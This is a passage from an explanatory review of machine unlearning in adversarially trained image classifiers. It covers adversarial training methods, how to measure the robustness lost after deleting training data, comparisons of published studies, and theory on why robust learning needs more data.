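# Machine unlearning in adversarially trained models: does removing training data erode robustness?

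## Adversarial training and the deletion of training data

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs. Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular training examples from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers long studied the two separately. In *MUter*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2023) presented an unlearning method for adversarially trained models, the first they knew of. In *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2024) asked whether unlearning makes such models easier to attack. The literature on unlearning in adversarially trained models began with these two papers and is still small.

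### Adversarial examples

A change too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify a photograph. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), using a picture of a panda and GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. For every pixel value, they computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. Then they moved every value by 0.007 in the direction that increased the loss, which is about the smallest step an ordinary eight-bit image file can store. GoogLeNet classified the result as a gibbon.

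Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect as the sum of many small changes. Suppose a unit in the network adds up $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$. If every input shifts by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. An image has many thousands of pixel values, so even a tiny $\epsilon$ can change the sum a lot.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit called the perturbation budget, so that the model misclassifies it. The common convention for images lets every pixel value change by up to the budget. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

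Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test inputs that a classifier classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the percentage that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The two can differ greatly. In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a CIFAR-10 network trained in the ordinary way had 95.01% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy.

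### Training on the worst perturbation

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put in place of each example's loss the largest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause. For a training set of $n$ examples the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i),$$

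where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_i$ for an image, $y_i$ for its correct label, $\delta_i$ for the perturbation and $\epsilon$ for the budget. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training against that attack. If the objective gets close to zero, no permitted perturbation fools the network on the training examples, whatever attack somebody invents later.

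For a deep network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient, and $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. The steps go up the loss, although the method is called projected gradient descent. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

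If one pixel in a training image has the value 100, the search might start at 103, a random point within the budget. A forward pass through the network gives the loss, and a backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. If the gradient at this pixel is positive, the value rises to 105. Two more positive gradients bring it to 107 and then to 109, which is outside the budget, so the projection sets it to 108. All the other pixels move at the same time. After seven rounds, the training procedure computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed image and uses it to update the weights, as ordinary training would with the clean image.

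This last step is not obviously valid, since the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights change. Danskin's theorem justifies it for continuously differentiable functions by showing that the gradient at the inner maximiser gives a descent direction for the min-max problem. Real networks violate the theorem's assumptions, because their activation functions have kinks and the search finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues defend the step empirically. The adversarial loss fell steadily in their training runs, and when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images, the end points had very similar losses. This is decent evidence that one run does about as well as gradient-based search can, though it cannot exclude a rare, much worse perturbation that gradients fail to find.

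Adversarial training takes much more computing time than ordinary training. Ordinary training needs one forward and backward pass per batch of images. Adversarial training with $K$ inner steps needs $K$ such passes to build the perturbations and one more to update the weights, or about $K+1$ times the work. Shafahi and colleagues list 780 minutes for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 5,418 minutes for one trained with seven-step PGD, a factor of just under seven where the rule predicts eight. The rule runs a little high because the inner steps need gradients only with respect to the pixels, not the weights, so their backward passes take less computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) accordingly estimates that a ten-step procedure takes about nine times the computation of ordinary training. *Fast is better than free* (2020) rounds the factor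 to the number of inner steps.

### Weaker and stronger attacks, and TRADES

The attack on the panda picture was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step as large as the whole budget, $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$. It therefore needs little compute but is rather weak. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. At large budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to them and showed no resistance to PGD.

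The third attack that recurs in this literature is CW, named after Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. In its original form it has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest perturbation that works, by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_p + c\cdot f(x+\delta),$$

where $f$ is positive as long as some other class outscores the attacker's chosen one and drops to zero or below once the chosen class wins. The attacker searches for the smallest constant $c$ that still gives a misclassification. Studies of robust accuracy often borrow only the loss $f$ and run PGD on it within the usual budget, which is what Mądry and colleagues did; they measured 46.8%. A "CW" column in a table of results may therefore mean either version.

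Carlini and Wagner built the attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and their attack succeeded against it every time. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound that a better attack may lower, and figures measured under different attacks are not comparable.

Adversarial training also costs clean accuracy, and Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned that cost into something the trainer can adjust. They split the error under attack into two parts: inputs that the model gets wrong anyway, and inputs that it gets right but that lie within the budget of a decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

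$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second penalises any difference between the network's output on a clean input and on its worst perturbed neighbour, so it pushes boundaries away from the data. A larger $1/\lambda$ buys robustness with clean accuracy, as their runs on CIFAR-10 with a small network show (budget 0.031, twenty-step PGD):

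| $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Giving up the first four points of clean accuracy raises robustness by eighteen points, while giving up the last two raises it by only one. Anyone who compares a model before and after a deletion needs to look at both measures, because a procedure can improve one simply by sacrificing some of the other.

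### What counts as deleting data

Deleting data from a training set does not change a model that has already been trained on it. Researchers judge unlearning by comparing the model with one that was never trained on that data. The forget set, $S_u$, contains the points to be deleted, and the retained set, $S_r$, contains the rest. The original model is trained on both sets, and the retrained model is trained from scratch on $S_r$ alone. A deletion method turns the original model into the unlearned model, which should be as close as possible to the retrained model.

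For an adversarially trained model, Liu and colleagues define the target by the same min-max objective as before, summed over only the retained set. Ordinary retraining would also remove the data, but it would leave the model with no protection against adversarial attacks. Comparing the unlearned model with the retrained model, rather than with the original, matters because a network trained on fewer examples may be less robust for that reason alone. In that case, the deletion method would not be the cause of a fall in robust accuracy after deletion.

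Training involves chance: random initial weights, a random order of examples and, in PGD, random starting points. Two retrained models will differ, so the definitions compare probability distributions over models. Zhao and colleagues write $\mathcal{L}$ for the training procedure and $U$ for the deletion method. Unlearning is exact if

$$\Pr\big(U(S,\mathcal{L}(S),S_u)\big) = \Pr\big(\mathcal{L}(S_r)\big)$$

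for every training set $S$ and every forget set in it. Full retraining satisfies this trivially. So does sharded training, which splits the data among several sub-models and retrains only those whose share contained a deleted point.

Approximate methods adjust the existing weights and aim only to come near the retrained model. Some carry a guarantee, usually called $(\epsilon,\delta)$-unlearning or certified removal, which Xu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Unlearning*, trace to differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what a computation reveals about any one person. In words: no outcome is much more likely after unlearning than after retraining, or the other way round. Since $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ already stand for the budget and the perturbation, it is safer to follow Zhao and colleagues, who write $\gamma$ and $\zeta$. For every set $Z$ of possible models,

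$$\Pr(U(S,\mathcal{L}(S),S_u)\in Z) \le e^{\gamma}\Pr(\mathcal{L}(S_r)\in Z)+\zeta,$$
$$\Pr(\mathcal{L}(S_r)\in Z) \le e^{\gamma}\Pr(U(S,\mathcal{L}(S),S_u)\in Z)+\zeta.$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\zeta = 0$, no outcome is more than about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other. When both are zero, unlearning is exact. The usual purpose is privacy, for instance to defeat membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a point was in its training data. But $Z$ can be any set of models, such as all those with robust accuracy below 40%. A method that met the guarantee for an adversarially trained network, with small $\gamma$ and $\zeta$, therefore could not be much more likely than retraining to produce such a model.

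The simplest approximate method is the first-order update of Warnecke and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*. It changes the weights once, using only gradients:

$$\theta^{u} = \theta^{*} + \tau\sum_{i\in S_u}\nabla_\theta L(\theta^{*}, x_i, y_i).$$

Here $\theta^*$ are the original weights and $\tau$ is a small step size. The step raises the loss on the forget set because it adds the gradient, which training would subtract. Warnecke and colleagues derive their update from a Taylor expansion, but a shorter argument gives the same result. If training has converged, the gradient of the total loss is about zero. The total loss is the sum of the losses on the retained and forget sets, so their gradients are roughly equal and opposite, and a step that raises the loss on the forget set also lowers it on the retained set.

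The derivation does not determine the step size $\tau$, which has to be tuned. *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) gives a second-order version that replaces $\tau$ with the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives. In an adversarially trained model, the gradient that is near zero is that of the adversarial loss, so the derivation holds only if the update uses the perturbed inputs $x_i+\delta_i$. With clean inputs, the two gradients no longer cancel.

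### Where the two tasks meet

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased, and California has a similar law. The article does not mention trained models, but Xu and colleagues read these laws as covering the removal of a person's data from a model, and Liu and colleagues add that US regulators have even required the deletion of models derived from user data. Mądry and colleagues wanted face recognition and malware detection, among other systems, to resist attack, and face recognisers are built from personal data that people may ask to have erased. The owner of a face recogniser therefore has a strong reason to train adversarially, but retraining can take a lot of computation. By Shafahi and colleagues' account, seven-step PGD training of a wide network on CIFAR-10, a small benchmark, took about four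 days on one graphics processor of the time, and one group used 128 processors for ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues' own method is faster because it reuses each backward pass for both the weights and the perturbation. It reached 46.82% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 785 minutes, against 45.84% in 5,418 minutes for seven-step PGD, so an owner who used it for the original training has a much weaker case for avoiding retraining.

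"Robust unlearning" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean that the model still withstands perturbed inputs after the deletion. Zhao and colleagues use this sense, and call an unlearned model robust at an input if its prediction stays the same for every perturbation within the budget. (Robust accuracy is stricter, since it also requires the prediction to be correct.) In other work, much of it on language models, the phrase means that the forgetting withstands attempts to undo it, such as a little further training to restore the deleted knowledge. A model can have either property without the other. A face recogniser could lose every trace of a person's photographs but become trivial to fool with altered pixels, or it could keep its full resistance to altered pixels but recognise that person again after an hour of fine-tuning. From here on, robustness means resistance to perturbed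 inputs unless stated otherwise.

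## How much robustness is lost: how to measure it and what studies have found

Measuring how much robustness a deletion has cost takes three models under the same attack: the original model, the retrained model and the unlearned model. A comparison of only the original and the unlearned model mixes up two losses with different causes. If $R_o$, $R_r$ and $R_u$ are the robust accuracies of the original, retrained and unlearned models, the total loss splits like this:

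$$R_o - R_u = (R_o - R_r) + (R_r - R_u).$$

$R_o - R_r$ is the robustness lost from having less data. $R_r - R_u$ is the robustness lost because of the unlearning method, and a better method could avoid it.

In an invented example, the original model has a robust accuracy of 50.0%, the retrained model 49.2% and the unlearned model 44.0%. Of the 6.0-point fall, 0.8 points come from having less data and 5.2 from the unlearning method. Without the retrained model for comparison, an owner would attribute all six points to the method. That would be a small error here, but if the retrained model had scored 45.0%, five of the six points would come from the missing data, and even a perfect method could recover only one.

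Some researchers report the fall as a "drop ratio". If that means the fall divided by the original robust accuracy, the ratio here is 6.0/50.0, or 12%. A fall from 25% to 22% has the same ratio but involves half as many test images. Readers therefore need the original robust accuracy to convert the ratio back into percentage points.

An unlearned model can also have higher robust accuracy than the retrained one, but this doesn't necessarily mean the unlearning worked well. In the example, leaving every weight unchanged gives 50.0%, 0.8 points more than retraining, without deleting anything. Robust accuracy therefore means little without some evidence that the data has been removed. Clean accuracy should also be reported for all three models.

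### When having less data helps

The loss from having less data can be negative. This happens when the forget set is a whole class, since a classifier with fewer possible answers has an easier job. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, deleted classes from ordinarily trained networks and attacked the results with FGSM and PGD. Their figures for the classes that stayed include all three models, which is unusual in this literature:

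| Model | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | PGD gap to retrained model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.9% | 64.0% | 2.2 |
| Retrained | 80.2% | 66.2% | – |
| Logit masking | 82.0% | 65.2% | 1.0 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 81.5% | 64.6% | 1.6 |
| SalUn | 80.2% | 63.5% | 2.7 |
| Random relabelling | 80.1% | 61.9% | 4.3 |
| New last layer, then fine-tuning | 78.2% | 59.2% | 7.0 |
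| Gradient ascent | 25.1% | 20.0% | 46.2 |

Under PGD, the retrained model scores 2.2 points higher than the original. Selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set, therefore looks like a small gain compared with the original model (64.6% against 64.0%) but a small loss compared with the retrained one.

Logit masking changes no weights. It sets the network's output for the deleted class to minus infinity at prediction time, so the network never predicts that class. This alone raises accuracy under PGD from 64.0% to 65.2%, so about half of the retrained model's advantage may come from ruling out one wrong answer. Of the methods in the table, masking comes closest to retraining, even though everything the network learned from the deleted class is still in its weights.

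These networks had no adversarial training. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of about zero at the usual perturbation budget, so networks that keep 64% accuracy under PGD must have been tested with a much smaller budget or on easier images. Hatami and colleagues also used only one random seed. The table shows why the comparison needs a retrained model, but it can't be used to estimate how many points an adversarially trained model would lose.

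### How many runs it takes

The 0.8 points in the invented example are difficult to measure. Robust accuracy is a proportion of test images, and CIFAR-10 has 10,000 of them. Near 50%, the standard error of one measurement is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10{,}000}} = 0.005,$$

or 0.5 points. For the difference between two independent measurements it is about 0.7 points, nearly as large as the difference itself. The 5.2 points lost to the method are more than seven times that.

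The two measurements are not independent, because both models are tested on the same images, and this makes the estimated difference more precise. Suppose that only one of the models withstands the attack on 10% of 10,000 images. Both models have the same result on the remaining images, so those images add no noise to the difference. The standard error of the difference then shrinks to about $\sqrt{0.10/10{,}000}$, or 0.3 points. This calculation requires the result for every image, so testers should keep those results as well as the totals.

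The random seed of each training run adds noise, as does the choice of test images. If seeds alone typically move the result by half a point, one original and one retrained model can differ by 0.7 points even when no data has been deleted. Only more training runs reduce this noise. With five runs of each model, it falls to about 0.3 points.

An owner usually has just one original model, which may be unusually robust. If the owner trained several and deployed the most robust, an average retrained model will look worse even if the deleted data made no difference. The owner can avoid this by retraining the same number of models and picking the most robust, or by comparing the average of the original runs with the average of the retrained runs.

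The unlearning step also needs repeated runs, because the results of some deletion methods vary widely between runs. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) shows this in ordinarily trained networks. It compares deletion from networks at an early point in training with deletion after "grokking", a late jump in performance on new data long after the network has fitted its training set. With gradient ascent on 15% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the measure of forgetting had a standard deviation of 15.91 points across runs from the early point and 1.34 points after grokking, so a single run from the early point would have given almost no information about the method. Results also vary between random forget sets of the same size, so a claim about deleting 5% of the data should be tested on more than one random 5% sample.

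### Which attack to use

The choice of attack can easily affect measured robustness more than the deletion does. On Mądry and colleagues' network, accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under twenty-step PGD differ by ten points, nearly twice the loss from the unlearning method in the invented example. A fair comparison therefore requires testing all three models with the same attack, budget, number of steps and number of random restarts.

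AutoAttack is the usual standard for measuring robust accuracy. It is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and use different loss functions. The third looks for the nearest point on the other side of a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, works without gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if the model's output gets worse. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. In the paper that introduced AutoAttack, it gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for nearly all the defences tested.

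RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In a copy of its table in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, the top model is from 2023 and has 71.07% robust accuracy and 93.27% clean accuracy. Newer models may have passed it since. The robust accuracy is an upper bound, since other attacks may lower it further. The table therefore also lists the lowest robust accuracy found with any attack and flags models for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. Most deletion studies start from standard seven-step PGD training, which produces models with robust accuracy some twenty points or more below that of the top model.

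That leading model also trained on 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. If the image generator learned from the same 50,000 photographs, a photograph removed from the classifier's training set still influences the synthetic images, so strict retraining would also require a new generator trained without that photograph.

Testing only with a weak attack, such as single-step FGSM, can hide the robustness lost through unlearning. In Hatami and colleagues' table, random relabelling is 0.1 points worse than retraining under FGSM but 4.3 points worse under PGD. Replacing the last layer and fine-tuning is 1.9 points worse under FGSM and 7.0 points worse under PGD. SalUn, which also relabels the forget set but updates only the weights that matter most to it, matches retraining under FGSM but is 2.7 points worse under PGD. Again, these are ordinary networks,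 but there is no obvious reason why a single-step attack should reveal more of the loss in adversarially trained ones.

Evaluators must also run the attack afresh on each model. Perturbed images saved from the original model's evaluation were optimized against that model's weights, so reusing them tends to make the unlearned model look more robust than it is. A perturbation that barely pushes an image over the original model's decision boundary may not cross the new one, and any new weak spots elsewhere go untested.

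Masked gradients are a more awkward problem. The gradients that PGD relies on stop being useful, although the model is no harder to fool. A deletion method could cause this by accident if it pushed the network's outputs to extreme values, so that the top class led all the others by a huge margin. The predicted classes and decision boundaries would stay the same, but the network would give its answer a probability of practically one. The loss would then be almost flat around the image, and rounding errors could decide the sign of the gradient. PGD would fail to make progress, and the measured robust accuracy would be misleadingly high. Partly for this reason, one of AutoAttack's two PGD versions uses a loss that doesn't change when all the outputs grow by the same factor.

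Some simple checks catch most cases. Accuracy should keep falling as the perturbation budget grows, and reach about zero once the budget is large enough to turn any image grey. PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM, and running PGD for more steps should not reduce the damage. If Square Attack succeeds on many images where the gradient attacks failed, something is wrong with the gradients. Images perturbed to fool the retrained model should also fool the unlearned model less often than images perturbed for the unlearned model directly.

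### Measurements on adversarially trained models

The clearest report of a large loss comes from Zhao and colleagues. They used the first-order update to remove a random 2% to 10% of the training images from adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They then attacked the unlearned networks with FGSM, seven-step PGD and thirty-step CW at a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy fell markedly on both datasets. The axis of their plot is labelled up to a "robust accuracy drop ratio" of 30% for SVHN and 15% for CIFAR-10, which suggests that the largest falls were roughly that large.

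Zhao and colleagues don't define the drop ratio, so it is hard to convert to percentage points. If the original model had 50% robust accuracy, a drop ratio of 15% would mean a loss of 7.5 points if it is relative to the original, or 15 points if it is a plain difference. They also don't mention a retrained model in this experiment, so their result doesn't separate the loss caused by the first-order update from the loss caused by having less data.

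I would expect most of it to be the update, at least for small forget sets.

Deleting 2% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images leaves 49,000, so a marked fall in robustness would be hard to attribute to a shortage of data. At 10%, the cause is less clear because the retrained model has 5,000 fewer images to learn from.

In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues also tested very small random deletions as a baseline for their targeted ones. For each of a set of test images that the adversarially trained network classified correctly, they deleted up to 100 training images and then attacked again. Deleting randomly chosen images was not very effective at making these attacks succeed. So a hundred random deletions do little to reduce robustness, at least on a given test image, though a thousand or more may reduce it a lot.

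Liu and colleagues included retrained models. In their simplest experiments, they adversarially trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, on images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7 and on a table of forest measurements. They deleted one to five training points, then 1% to 5% of the data. Besides their own method, MUter, they tested six methods that were designed for ordinary models and use second derivatives or approximations to them.

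When only a few points were deleted, accuracy on perturbed inputs barely changed for most methods. With larger deletions, it fell clearly for all six older methods, while MUter's stayed high and closest to that of the retrained model. The retrained model also lacked the deleted data, so the drop came from the unlearning methods. Clean accuracy showed no significant drop for any method, so checking it alone would not have revealed the loss.

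Three of the six older methods compute their updates on perturbed training inputs, as adversarial training does, but they lost robustness too. Unlike MUter, they don't account for how the perturbations change when the weights change.

Liu and colleagues then adversarially trained a large network, a Wide ResNet, on one dataset, froze every layer except the last, and fine-tuned that layer adversarially on a second dataset. They used a shrunken version of ImageNet before fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, and photographs of a hundred celebrities before fine-tuning on Lacuna-10, which contains photographs of ten others. They deleted up to 8% of the second dataset, about 4,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 350 for Lacuna-10. MUter again came closest to retraining in both clean and robust accuracy.

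This is encouraging, but the frozen layers make the test easy. All the network's features, and much of its resistance to perturbations, come from data outside the deletion request. Deletion can change only how the last layer weighs those features. The retrained model also has only its last layer retrained, so it should lose little from having less data. Lacuna-10 has just 1,000 test images, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, and small differences between methods on that dataset are probably noise.

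Unlearning methods that offer a formal deletion guarantee often add random noise to the weights to hide remaining traces of the deleted data. When Liu and colleagues deleted 5% of Lacuna-10 and added increasing amounts of noise, every method got worse, though MUter remained the best. Part of the loss from a method can therefore come from noise that its designers chose to add for privacy.

*AMUN* (2025) describes deleting 10% of CIFAR-10 from adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks and testing the forgetting with a membership inference attack. The attack did no better than random guessing at telling deleted images from test images. This is evidence that approximate deletion can work on adversarially trained networks, but it doesn't show how deletion affects their robust accuracy.

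### Measurements on ordinary models

Most other recent measurements come from networks without adversarial training. In *Fairness and Robustness in Machine Unlearning*, Tran and Woo (2025) compared five approximate unlearning methods with retraining. They trained a ResNet50 and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, then deleted the whole truck class. The paper describes no adversarial training for either model. They attacked the models using FGSM with a step size of 0.001 for the ResNet and 0.01 for the transformer. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 is about 31 times the smaller step and three times the larger one.

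| Method | ResNet50, clean | ResNet50, attacked | ViT, clean | ViT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 92% | 52% | 75% | 63% |
| Continued training on retained set | 88% | 25% | 73% | 60% |
| Boundary Shrink | 92% | 45% | 72% | 58% |
| Random labels | 78% | 22% | 73% | 58% |
| SalUn | 82% | 12% | 69% | 56% |
| SCRUB | 88% | 19% | 75% | 62% |

The clean accuracy figures are for test images of the retained classes. Tran and Woo conclude that all the approximate methods make models more vulnerable, and with the ResNet, these methods are 7 to 40 points behind retraining under attack. Lower clean accuracy doesn't explain these gaps. SCRUB, for example, is 4 points behind retraining on clean images and 33 points behind under attack.

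In the transformer, by contrast, the gaps are 1 to 7 points under attack and 0 to 6 points on clean images. The approximate methods lose most of this accuracy even without an attack. I don't think these figures show a separate loss of robustness in the transformer beyond one to three points.

Tran and Woo don't report the original models' accuracy under attack, so we can't tell whether continued training reduced robustness. This method has no special deletion step. It trains the original network for another 50 epochs on the retained images, with the same settings as before. The resulting ResNet has less than half the retrained network's accuracy under attack. The extra training may have caused this gap. But the original ResNet may already have been at 25%, in which case the method did no harm and the retrained network is more robust than the original.

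Tran and Woo's own explanation is the "fairness gap". For each layer that normalises the network's features, they compute how much the features vary within each class, then subtract the smallest variation from the largest. They conjecture that a wider gap makes a model more vulnerable. In the ResNet, the three methods with unstable gaps (random labels, SalUn and SCRUB) do have the lowest accuracy under attack. Continued training is an exception, as they acknowledge, because its gap resembles the retrained network's but its accuracy under attack is barely higher than that of those three methods. In the transformer, Boundary Shrink has a normal gap but ties on accuracy under attack with random labels, which has a wide gap. With only six models per network and two exceptions, the conjecture is at best worth testing further.

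Like Tran and Woo, Hatami and colleagues deleted classes from ordinary networks with SalUn and with random relabelling, but the two studies measured very different gaps in robustness. In one, SalUn ended up 2.7 points behind retraining under PGD, and random relabelling 4.3 points behind. In the other, the gaps under FGSM were 40 and 30 points. The studies used different networks, learning rates and lengths of fine-tuning. Hatami and colleagues fine-tuned for ten epochs and adjusted the settings for some datasets and networks, while Tran and Woo fine-tuned for fifty epochs. The choice of method alone is evidently a poor guide to how much robustness is lost, so results should be reported with the settings used.

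### What could reconcile the results

For adversarially trained models, Zhao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both found that very small deletions have little effect. Both also found that methods designed for ordinary models can reduce robustness when the forget set reaches a few per cent of the data, at least if Liu and colleagues' linear models are counted. They disagree about how large the loss is in a deep network. Zhao and colleagues found marked losses from random deletion, whereas Liu and colleagues' best method stayed close to retraining, but their experiments differ in several ways at once.

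The first-order update sums over all the deleted examples, so deleting 10% of the data with the same step size $\tau$ can move the weights about five times as far as deleting 2%, as long as the gradients point in similar directions. Part of the growing loss in Zhao and colleagues' plot could therefore come from larger updates. A smaller $\tau$ might reduce that loss, but it might also reduce forgetting. Second-order methods such as MUter have no freely chosen step size, because the second derivatives set the length of the step in each direction.

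Another difference is that Liu and colleagues froze the feature layers of their deep networks, so their deletions could not change the features, whereas a first-order update applied to the whole network changes every layer. Both the older methods and MUter might well do much worse on a network with no frozen layers.

The studies also use different baselines. Zhao and colleagues measure the fall in robustness from the original model, which includes the loss from having less data, while Liu and colleagues measure each method's distance from the retrained model. This is probably the least important reason their results differ, because a few per cent of CIFAR-10 is not much data to lose.

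The attacks are unlikely to be responsible. Liu and colleagues trained their networks with ten-step PGD and Zhao and colleagues tested with seven-step PGD, both at a budget of 8/255. Neither used AutoAttack in these experiments, so both probably overestimated robust accuracy somewhat.

A simple experiment could separate these explanations. One could adversarially train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then delete the same random 5% of the training data with the first-order update, once in all layers and once in only the last layer, trying several values of $\tau$ for each. One could then compare these models with five retrained models under AutoAttack. If the robustness loss disappears when only the last layer changes, the frozen layers protected Liu and colleagues' networks. If it shrinks with $\tau$ while forgetting stays equally good, the loss Zhao and colleagues found was largely due to tuning.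 If neither happens, the first-order update itself is the cause.

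## Why deleting data can undo robustness

Deleting training data can weaken a robust model in three ways. The model has fewer examples to learn from, the deleted data includes the training images most similar to some test images, and the deletion step may push the weights away from the robust solution. The first two also weaken a model retrained without the deleted data, but the third affects only the unlearned model.

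### Robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a problem simple enough to solve on paper. Each example consists of $d$ measurements and belongs to one of two classes, $y=+1$ or $y=-1$:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g.$$

The positive class is centred at $\theta$ and the negative class at $-\theta$, and $g$ is standard Gaussian noise. The length of $\theta$ is $\sqrt d$, so its entries are typically about 1 in absolute value. The noise level $\sigma$ may be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

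One training example is enough for good clean accuracy. The classifier that predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$, where $w$ is that example multiplied by its label, has an error of at most 1% with high probability.

Suppose $d$ is 10,000, every entry of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $\sigma$ is 5. The noise in each measurement is five times the signal, but when the measurements are combined, the signals add up and the noise largely cancels. For a new positive example, the score $w\cdot x$ averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550. It falls below zero in far fewer than one in a thousand cases.

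An attacker who can change every measurement by up to 0.5 does the most damage by moving each one against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights. After one training example, the weights are mostly noise, and their absolute values sum to about 40,700. The attack therefore lowers the score by 20,350, from 10,000 to well below zero, and nearly always succeeds. If the classifier averages 25 training examples instead, most of the noise disappears from the weights, and the sum of their absolute values falls to about 11,700. The attack then lowers the score by only 5,850, which leaves it almost six standard deviations above zero.

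For a fixed budget $\epsilon$ that is not too small, Schmidt and colleagues prove that this averaging classifier needs a number of examples proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$. They also prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every algorithm has an expected robust error of practically 50%, the same as guessing. In the proof, a small sample gives the learner only an imprecise estimate of where the two classes lie. The attacker can then shift both estimated classes to the same place without exceeding the budget, which makes them indistinguishable.

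How much extra data robustness requires depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every measurement is $+1$ or $-1$, and rounding each input to the nearer value undoes any perturbation smaller than 1. One example is then enough for robust accuracy too. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the images are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding layer reduced the amount of data that networks needed. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

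Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, give a more concrete reason why photographs are hard. They split the CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 directions, ordered from most to least variance. Removing the first 512 leaves only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on the remainder reached about 85% test accuracy. Training on just the last 1,024, which hold 0.02% of the variance, still gave 39%, compared with 10% for guessing. A robust classifier can't use such faint signals, because a small perturbation erases them. It has to learn from the high-variance features, which generalise less well from the same number of images.

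### What losing 5% of the data should cost

The square-root law compares one example with dozens or hundreds, so it doesn't predict the effect of cutting a training set from 50,000 images to 47,500. To predict that, we need the slope of robust accuracy against training set size. Published experiments allow several rough estimates of this slope.

Doubling the training set raised robust accuracy by about 5 points in Prach and Lampert's CIFAR-10 experiments. Deleting 5% of the data is $\log_2(1/0.95)=0.074$ of a halving, so it should lower robust accuracy by about $0.074\times 5$, or 0.4 points. However, their networks limit how fast each layer's output can change instead of using adversarial training. This gives a guaranteed robust accuracy, and the attack budget limits the perturbation's overall length instead of the change to each pixel.

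For adversarial training proper, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* fits the loss on CIFAR-10 with a formula,

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E,$$

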